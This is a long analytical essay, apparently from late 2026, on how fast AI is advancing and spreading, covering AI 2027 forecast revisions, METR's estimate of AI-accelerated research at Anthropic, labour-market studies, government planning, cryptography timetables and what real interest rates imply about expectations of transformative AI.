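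The AI Futures Project's record is unusually easy to check because *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) attached numbers to its story of AI's next few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded each number by comparing how fast the real and predicted figures changed. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

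The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that AI progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in its AI 2027 scenario. It raised that estimate to about 75 percent in July and 70 to 90 percent by August. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress from April 2025 onward runs at 65 percent of the predicted pace, this transition happens between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 90 percent, it happens between about March 2027 and May 2028. These percentages average very different measures, so strong sales figures can hide slow progress in research.

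The group's own dates have moved a great deal in the meantime. These are the medians for the automated coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In under eight months, Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from almost four years to fifteen months. In August he had given even odds of a SAR, a harder milestone, before 2029, but since the November revision the whole group considers it likely in 2027. Before these changes, the forecasts had been moving later. When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later, and during 2025 they pushed those medians back.

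### Fixing a plan to a date that moves

A company that took *AI 2027* literally in April 2025 might have cancelled every project due after 2027. It would have had reason to revive them at the start of 2026, when the forecast dates had moved later, and to cancel them again in November. It would have lost staff, contracts and some credibility each time, and might have finished nothing.

Forecasters should change their minds when they get more evidence, so these revisions don't mean they were careless. Nobody can know in advance which way a good forecast will move next, because any predictable change would already be in it. Its users can only know roughly how far it tends to move. Kokotajlo's median moved two years in eight months, so a plan that makes sense only if the date is right to within two years is a bet that the forecast won't move that far again.

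Changes in a forecast most disrupt plans that end near the forecast date. On Kokotajlo's December 2025 figures, a research project due in late 2028 looked fairly safe from automated coders, but by November 2026 it looked likely to finish after AI could do the research better. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will be able to do expert work before the accounting student graduates in 2030, and even if its forecast is three years too early, the threshold will come six years before she breaks even. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, she will have recovered her costs at least a decade before the threshold is crossed. A good reason to trust one forecast over the other will help her much more than the next quarterly revision of either.

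### Why they still disagree

People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it than people who find the idea silly. Superforecasters earned the name on questions about wars, elections and treaties, where assuming that things will go on much as before is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked AI forecasting experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent in scenarios where AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how capable AI would become, and less of it was about what would follow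 from that capability.

Todd's results suggest that assuming continuity has worked poorly in AI, at least since 2024. Todd made a similar mistake himself. He was unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend held.

Private information also matters, because researchers at AI companies may have seen better models than the public has. AI Futures Project gives some weight to repeated predictions, from company researchers it respects, that research will soon be automated. It reasons, fairly, that if nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so it must count a little in favour that some of them do.

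But insiders don't seem to know the answer either. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Outsiders have to rely on conclusions whose basis they can't see. Cotra, who works at METR but had not read the unredacted report, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the report "naively" points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. The AI Futures Project says the same report was the biggest single reason it changed its own forecast. Two of the most prominent early forecasts of the autumn therefore rest heavily on one document, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

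Company leaders have a financial incentive to name early dates, since the expectation of AGI attracts investment. Anthropic has gone further than most by predicting powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, tries to state it precisely enough to test, and explains why it will probably prove wrong. The test is only months away, and a clear failure would be a good reason to discount the company's next date. Campaigners have incentives too. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and the case for one is stronger if the danger is close. They publish numerical forecasts and score them in public, which few company executives do, and this is a reasonable protection against wishful thinking.

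The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether skill at checkable work will carry over to work that nobody can check quickly. If it does, AI with a task horizon that doubles every few months will be able to do accountancy fairly soon after software. If it doesn't, AI could prove theorems for years and still judge poorly which client is hiding something. The evidence of 2026 weakens the case for 2050, because AI has already done much more than the panel's members expected. It doesn't justify confidence in 2027 while models still fail at judging research and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon. Even odds of crossing the threshold within about five years is a defensible middle position, and the student would be unwise to plan as though anyone knew the year.

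## Whether AI is speeding up its own development, and how fast the effects spread

The student's risk depends on how quickly AI companies build a system that can do an accountant's job and how quickly accounting firms adopt it. Suppose the companies need eight more years at their old pace and the firms another ten. If the companies double their pace, her wait falls from 18 years to 14. If the firms need only one year, the same doubling cuts it from nine years to five. Faster research therefore matters most to people whose employers adopt new tools quickly.

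Evidence about AI companies improved a great deal in November 2026, although most of it is secret. What we have on everyone else is older and patchier.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the company's own use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

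The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created by combining dozens of benchmarks into one score. A combined index is the usual way to compare models over several years because no single test stays hard enough for that long. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

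| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The first three rows are calculations from scores. The last is an opinion held by most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project, and it covers only well-specified tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but is much less sure what did. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

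If progress is running at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. Treating the acceleration as a ratio instead gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that it also redacted the reasons for crediting AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but the public can't see that analysis either.

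METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this suggests that METR got the answer wrong, but readers are trusting a small team whose future access depends partly on the company it was assessing.

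Anthropic's public risk report for August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The company's safety policy treats a doubling attributable to AI as a threshold, but measurements of this kind are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

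By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thinks that it already has.

### Why a doubling takes much more than twice the work

"1.7 times faster progress" is a much stronger claim than "staff get 1.7 times as much done", for reasons that Cotra sets out.

AI gets better partly because companies use more computing power in training and partly because researchers find ways to get more from the same amount. AI research assistants mainly affect the second part. If software improvements supplied a share w of past progress, and growth in computing power stays the same, then making overall progress k times as fast requires software to improve

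1 + (k − 1)/w

times as fast. With k at 1.7 and w at one half, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast. With w at two thirds, it has to improve about 2.05 times as fast.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more of it. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or between four and six times for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

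Even that may be too low. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more and more effort. Starting from a full doubling, Cotra roughly guesses that Anthropic's researchers must now be getting about ten times as much done. She compares this to giving each of them ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating.

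The result depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to experiments, which nobody has measured well. If experiments mattered much more, so that software progress rose only with the 0.3 power of labour, a 2.4-fold speed-up would need about 18 times the labour. If labour mattered more, with a power of 0.7, it would need 3.5 times. Either way, the model gives reason to doubt that the same tools will transform the whole economy at once. Even at a company that had the best models first and staff eager to use them, a roughly tenfold gain for each worker may have only doubled the pace of progress on the final product.

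### What the company's own figures add

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report the share of research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. On the first of these, Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by September, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

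That sounds close to the evidence Narayanan told Cotra would change his mind. But leading a piece of research isn't the same as managing people or a budget. METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures lines of code and not their quality. Even so, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that a researcher's total output has more than doubled. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

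The assumption about quality is the most doubtful. METR's *Notes* include a test in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. They would have rejected about half. Anthropic's engineers presumably review code before merging it, so that rate doesn't carry over directly, but it is easier to produce a lot of code that passes tests than a lot of code that people want to keep.

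Staff also report their own speed-up, which now averages about twelve times. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but the agreement is weak confirmation because people are poor judges of their own speed-up. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little information about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown how badly people can misjudge the help they get from AI.

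### The developers who were slower with AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent.

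The trial became the favourite evidence of people who thought AI coding tools were overrated. It now mainly describes early 2025, when the programmers were using much weaker models and often had to clean up the output. But it still shows that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. If a task took 1.19 times as long as usual but felt as though it took 0.8 times as long, they overestimated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the reported speed-up at Anthropic by the same factor gives a speed-up of about eight times, though nobody knows whether the error is larger or smaller when AI does whole tasks.

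METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but couldn't complete it. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that many people read the partial results as proof of an 18 percent gain, which METR had not claimed. METR could not maintain a comparison group because more and more programmers refused to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task took. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR as calling the data an unreliable signal that probably understated the speed-up.

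The best-designed measurement of programmers' productivity is out of date, and the attempt to replace it failed because programmers liked the tools too much to work without them. Their refusal is some evidence that AI helps, although the 2025 group liked the tools too.

### The case that the estimate is too high

Most of the sceptical arguments concern one family of models, Anthropic's Mythos, which is larger and stronger than the company's earlier Opus models. The first version of Mythos scored far above the previous trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power than its trend implied, in which case later models could fall back towards a slower pace. The company may also tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own version of the index.

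METR's data count against a single jump in scores with no change in the underlying rate of improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that scores from public models alone could fit that pattern. Scores from unreleased models rule it out, because they keep rising at a faster rate after the jump.

A mixture of the two is harder to dismiss. dprkay (2026) reworked METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase in slope, it is making progress about 1.5 times as fast. By the same reasoning as before, Anthropic's researchers would have to be three or four times as productive. The lowest rounded figure in METR's main comparisons is 1.4, for all developers. If that figure describes Anthropic and AI caused 80 percent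 of the speedup, its researchers would still have to be at least twice as productive.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would mean that the higher figure is too high, while the second would suggest that 1.4 is too low. The published data don't settle which is right.

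The acceleration is more certain than its cause. AI progress has sped up sharply before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, around the time that companies began training models to reason at length, an idea that came from human researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and again credited reasoning models.

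When it discussed the first Mythos model, Anthropic attributed the upward bend in its index to advances by human researchers, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The notes also explain that the slope reflects the work that went into building a model, not what the model will contribute to the next one. In May, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. METR may be right that AI became the main cause within months of that, since stronger models arrived in the meantime. But METR cited no decisive public evidence for this, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out.

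METR's own staff did not expect this result, which deserves some weight as a reply to the sceptics. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People who change their views substantially after seeing confidential evidence are more persuasive than people whose views it confirms. For an outsider, an AI-driven speed-up of around 1.5 seems a reasonable guess, and 1.7 is entirely possible. Either would be a remarkable change from 2025, when the most careful trial available found that AI slowed programmers down.

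### How much had changed outside

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics and computer science that specialists had worked on for decades, including the Navier–Stokes problem. If this ability were spreading through the economy just as fast, one might expect to see it in wages, employment or growth.

AI's effect on the wider economy is hard to find so far. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or growth by now. Revenue is another rough check. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, which is extraordinary for companies of their age but less than a tenth of one percent of world output. Customers may get far more value from AI than they pay for it, but even if that value were ten times the revenue, it would be under 1 percent of world output.

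The most detailed studies of jobs are from 2025, so they describe the effects of much weaker systems. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including accountancy, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were already common at work, and users said they saved about 3 percent of their time. Yet neither pay nor hours had changed, and the data were good enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 1 percent.

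Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records covering millions of American workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since late 2022, while employment of older people had held steady or grown. They compared workers within the same firms, which helps rule out industry downturns as the explanation. Other causes remain possible, since firms had hired heavily just after the pandemic and interest rates then rose.

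The two findings are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 percent of an occupation, a 13 percent fall in their number reduces its total employment by only about 1 percent. A study of people who already have jobs will also miss those who were never hired. Hiring probably fell by more than 13 percent, because most young people who already had jobs kept them. The accounting student's plan to watch how many trainees firms hire is therefore better than watching average pay, which could stay flat for years after firms stop hiring beginners.

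Adoption by firms was still low. In the autumn of 2025, roughly one American firm in ten told the Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services. The figure doesn't measure how heavily those firms used it, and employees often use chatbots without the firm's involvement. But it does mean most businesses had not yet reorganised any part of their work around AI. The large gains from electric motors came from that kind of reorganisation.

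None of these figures can measure the effects of the autumn 2026 models. Statistics for a quarter come out months after it ends, and a firm that bought GPT-6 Astra in September would barely have finished testing it by December. Comparing November's theorems with last year's payrolls therefore means comparing the newest capability with the effects of an older one.

The mathematical results are also a poor test of how fast AI's effects spread. A proof changes what mathematicians know as soon as they check it, but it may give businesses nothing to adopt. Aircraft engineers, for example, already simulate airflow by computer, and they did so for decades without knowing the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem.

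### Why both camps can claim the gap

Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to run far ahead of their effects, so impressive proofs alongside little change in the statistics are what we would expect if they are right. Cotra expected AI companies to use their best systems mainly to build better ones, which would also leave the outside world looking much the same until it changed suddenly. The gap between capabilities and effects in December 2026 therefore does little to favor either view.

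A growing gap doesn't help either. Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles every d months, and businesses always use AI for tasks of the length that it could manage L months earlier. Capability will then be ahead of use by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every eight months and businesses take two years to put each advance to use, AI can do tasks eight times as long as the ones businesses give it. If the doubling time falls to four months and the lag stays at two years, the factor rises to 64. An observer would see the economy falling further behind, although businesses were adopting AI as quickly as before. The wider gap could be cited as proof by sceptics who think adoption is failing or by people who expect a sudden transformation.

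Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Cotra about the lag between a useful AI product going on sale and firms adopting it. To measure it, somebody would have to choose a task, record when a product that did it reliably and cheaply first went on sale and when half of the firms that could benefit were using it, then repeat this for tasks that AI learned a year or two later. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the lag will remain long for each new task, even where no law restricts adoption, because people still have to reorganise their work. If Cotra is right that better models can learn a job from fewer examples and need less human help to install, the lag should shrink with each generation of models.

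Ordinary software companies are the best place to look for evidence of how fast the effects spread. They can buy coding agents much like those that Anthropic's engineers use, few of them need a licence to change their products, and a mistake usually does less harm than it would in a hospital. The measure should be what customers receive, such as finished features or lower prices, because a count of work in progress can easily mislead, as Anthropic's eightfold increase in code shows. If a maker of payroll software is still delivering improvements at its 2024 pace in the middle of 2028, two years after Anthropic reported that increase, it will be hard to argue that accountants' offices will change within months. If firms like that are delivering several times as much by then, the slow-diffusion view will have failed in the industry where it was easiest to test, and a student halfway through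 an accounting degree should take that as a warning about her own industry.

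## How far ahead governments and markets can see

Software companies should show by mid-2028 whether AI's effects are spreading quickly. Governments and lenders can't wait that long, because they are committing money now to projects that will run into the 2030s. How well they can plan for AI depends partly on how far ahead they can forecast in general.

In the best-known test of expert foresight, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts more than 27,000 questions about elections, coups, treaties and economic growth over fifteen years ending in 2003. He compared their answers with amateurs' answers, random guesses and simple rules that extended past trends. Danzig (2011), in *Driving in the Dark*, quotes his conclusion: "we find few signs that expertise translates into greater ability" to forecast.

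The experts were also less accurate the further ahead they forecast. In the 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy had dropped close to chance by about five years out, which is half the time the accounting student needs to break even.

Some subjects stay predictable for longer than others. In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at judging which borders would move. A plausible reason is that a bomb takes years of work on reactors or enrichment plants, while a border can move within months. AI involves both slow and fast changes. Data centres take years to build and are hard to hide, so forecasters can say a fair amount about how much computing power there will be in 2029. But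 a new training method can appear within months, as the reasoning models of 2024 did.

### Planning for the forecast to be wrong

Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the Pentagon should keep making predictions but also design its equipment and procedures on the assumption that they will fail. American planners in 1990 did not anticipate the breakup of the Soviet Union, the attacks of September 2001, or the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The army's main tank, designed to fight Soviet forces, then had to operate in places without the infrastructure to keep it fueled.

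Danzig uses roadside bombs in Iraq as an example of a slow response. All the main types were apparent by 2004 or 2005, and from mid-2005 to early 2008 these bombs caused 50 to 80 percent of American deaths there. The Pentagon did not act on requests for better-protected vehicles until late 2007. One participant defended the delay by asking who had "the crystal ball" in 2003. Danzig agrees that nobody did, but concludes that the Pentagon needed a way to decide faster once the bombs appeared.

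He also advises the Pentagon to leave some choices, such as which software a system will run, until late in a project, to buy more equipment that it expects to replace soon, and to pay for rival designs even though that looks wasteful. He gives the example of a DARPA vaccine programme, which showed that it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. The researchers prepared a general production method and added the part specific to the virus later, so they didn't have to predict the virus. A labour ministry could similarly build a payment system able to reach any group of workers within weeks, whichever occupation AI changes first.

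Governments can shorten their plans and speed up their decisions only so far. Nobody can build a dam or a submarine to last only five years. A ministry that cuts its decision time from three years to one has done well by ordinary standards, but at the recent rate, the length of software tasks that AI can do would grow about tenfold during that year.

Many organisations plan for several scenarios instead of one. Danzig considers this good practice but warns that any short list of scenarios is arbitrary and may leave out what actually happens.

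### Rehearsing the arrival of AGI

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. Girven, who writes about the exercises for RAND, says their goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants had to recommend a course of action to the US president, and someone playing the National Security Advisor guided the discussion. They first heard from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American AI company asked for direct government support, having passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

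The advice depended on how much time participants thought they had to respond, which depended on how each defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Participants who worried more about China than about AI itself wanted to hold China back or speed America up, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

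Participants also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly, since both the Chinese deadline and the American company's request rested on such claims. This seems the soundest of their recommendations, because it helps under any definition. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules too, but these fit badly with a twelve-month deadline, because few companies can get permission for a power station, finance it and build it in a year.

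Other exercises in the *Infinite Potential* series use different crises. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), a mock committee of the government's most senior security officials responded to a robot insurgency. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions about an AI-generated virus with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

In all of these exercises, the organisers tell the players that a crisis has begun, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to a surprise than of whether they would see it coming. OpenAI's vague announcement in September 2026 suggests that officials may never get a moment as clear as the one in Two Moonshots.

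Forecasts also go unused because they are little help in choosing policies. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20 percent chance of some event doesn't show much about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to estimate how different investments or agreements would change the expected dates of events, which is closer to what a minister has to decide.

### What existing plans take for granted

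The Congressional Budget Office projects the US federal budget ten years ahead. In its 2026 projections, the economy grows by a little under 2 percent a year on average, and AI gives productivity only a small boost. At 1.8 percent a year, output in 2036 would be about a fifth higher than in 2026. Even in what Christiano calls a slow takeoff, output would double in four years.

This caution is reasonable because Congress needs one stable baseline to compare new laws against, and a baseline that moved with every AI forecast would be useless for that. It becomes a problem when legislators treat the baseline as a prediction and rely on it to promise thirty years of pensions.

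The Pentagon's Future Years Defense Program covers five years of spending, and officials revise it annually. It lists forces, equipment and money, so AI appears mainly as something to buy. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI. The committee must report by the end of January 2027, which leaves little time to influence the budget request that presidents normally send to Congress in February. The law closes the committee at the end of 2027, and the AI Futures Project thinks TED-AI may well have arrived by then.

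China's plan for 2026 to 2030 treats AI as a tool to spread through industry and public services. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of over 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. These diffusion targets suit the world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they would be a poor guide if AI began to replace the people it was supposed to assist.

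The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments, began as an annual publication in January 2025. Interim updates followed that October and November because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The report lays out evidence and possible paths without committing to a date for AGI, so it is easy to revise. A defence programme is much harder to revise, because by the time the forecast changes, contractors have hired staff and ordered steel.

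### Replacing older cryptography

Cryptography is a rare case of governments planning years ahead for a technical threshold whose date nobody knows. Much of the encryption that protects payments and websites would fail against a powerful enough quantum computer. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first replacement standards in August 2024. Under a draft timetable issued that November, NIST would discourage some of the most widely used older methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035.

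Work has to start long before the danger arrives, for a reason the cryptographer Michele Mosca put into an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it takes to replace the old method, and z the years until somebody can break it. An organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z

Suppose a bank finishes replacing its encryption in 2035 and must keep its customers' records private for ten years. The old encryption then has to hold until 2045, because a thief can copy encrypted records now and decrypt them later, when the means exist.

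In November 2026, Digg reported that Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a common cryptographic method. This gave little reason to change the timetable, since American government standards had ruled out keys of that length for new digital signatures after 2013. The finding does matter to organisations that still haven't finished replacing those keys.

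In December, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies issued a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause. They had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public, and had restricted access to the findings. Restricting access may well be the responsible course, but it means a bank cannot judge whether z has become shorter.

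The findings did add a different kind of risk. The official timetables follow the progress of quantum computers, large machines that take years to build, which gives some warning. Without such warning, a mathematical discovery can weaken a method that runs on ordinary computers, and in principle it could affect a new method as well as an old one, so switching methods once doesn't protect against it. Danzig's advice to favour adaptable equipment applies better here. Engineers can build systems that let them change the encryption without rebuilding everything else, a property they call crypto-agility.

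The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, secrecy gives defenders some time, and how they use it matters more than the exact date of the break. The bank can't control z, the time until the break, but cutting a year from y helps it as much as delaying the break by a year.

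### What interest rates should do if AI is near

Lenders risk money on their view of the future, so some economists look to them for a forecast. Danzig notes that hardly any professional fund managers consistently beat the stock market, and takes this as a sign that prediction is hard. It can also be a reason to trust market prices, since it suggests that prices already reflect most of what the professionals know.

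Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in ten years have no reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers must offer more to attract savings. A simple version of the model is

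r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The term γ measures how much people dislike having uneven consumption over time. A high γ means that someone who expects to be rich later badly wants to spend some of that wealth now.

With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1, ordinary growth of 1 percent and no extinction risk, r is 2 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent, the rate Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, r is 31 percent. An extinction risk of 2 percent a year would add two points. The growth effect is very uncertain because the usual estimates of γ run from 0.5 to 5, so growth of 30 percent could add between 15 and 150 points to r.

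However, investors are never certain of a boom, and the yield on a long-term bond averages over good and ordinary years. The table applies the model, with γ at 1, to a ten-year inflation-protected bond. The "boom" is seven years of 1 percent growth followed by three years of 30 percent growth.

| What investors expect over ten years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, for certain | 2.0% |
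| The boom, for certain | 10.7% |
| A 50% chance of the boom | 5.4% |
| A 20% chance of the boom | 3.2% |
| A 10% chance of extinction, otherwise ordinary growth | 3.1% |

A one-in-five chance of the boom does surprisingly little. The bond's payment is worth most to people who are alive and not rich, so the ordinary future dominates its price. If p is the chance that money will have become worthless within T years, because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want, it can add at most

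−ln(1 − p) / T

to the yield. For a 20 percent chance over ten years, that is 2.2 points. Long-term yields are therefore a reasonable test of whether lenders expect transformative AI, but a poor way to detect that they consider it a serious possibility.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a January 2023 post, when real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning to argue against early AGI. It overstated the case by calling a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years". A one-year rate depends on what lenders expect in the coming year, so it could stay low until shortly before the boom. The 30-year rate, then 1.6 percent, was much better evidence.

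### Yields in December 2026

Real yields have risen a good deal since. The ten-year American rate was 2.06 percent in July 2025 and 2.36 percent a year later, against a long-term average of 0.99 percent (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026). It reached 2.91 percent on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) gives 2.95 percent four days later.

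If the yield would have been 2 percent without AI, a yield of 2.95 percent corresponds to a 16 percent chance of the boom in the table. If it would have been at its long-term average, the chance is about 31 percent. Nobody knows the right starting point, so the calculation leaves open whether the chance is modest or fairly large. A 50 percent chance of a boom by 2036 would be hard to reconcile with either figure.

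Lenders could still accept the AI Futures Project's dates. The model is about growth, and AI could cross the threshold in 2027 without causing a boom by 2036. A lender who agreed with Lifland and colleagues about capability and with Narayanan and Kapoor about diffusion would accept an ordinary yield.

Much of the rise probably has nothing to do with expecting a boom. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that the increase in ten-year rates between February and September was mostly in real rates rather than expected inflation, but real rates can rise for several reasons. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth. If that share applies to the rise in real yields since July 2025, AI added about 0.18 percentage points,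 which corresponds to a 3 percent chance of the boom in the model.

AI can also raise interest rates by using up savings. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that by August real borrowing costs in the large economies were the highest in over ten years, while governments and AI companies were both selling more bonds. A lender can demand 3 percent because data-centre builders want to borrow so much, even if the lender doesn't believe the data centres will make anyone rich. A Reuters columnist thinks bond markets may at last be adjusting to AI spending plans and their economic effects, but American inflation-protected bonds also yielded around 4 percent in early 2000, when hardly anybody expected AGI.

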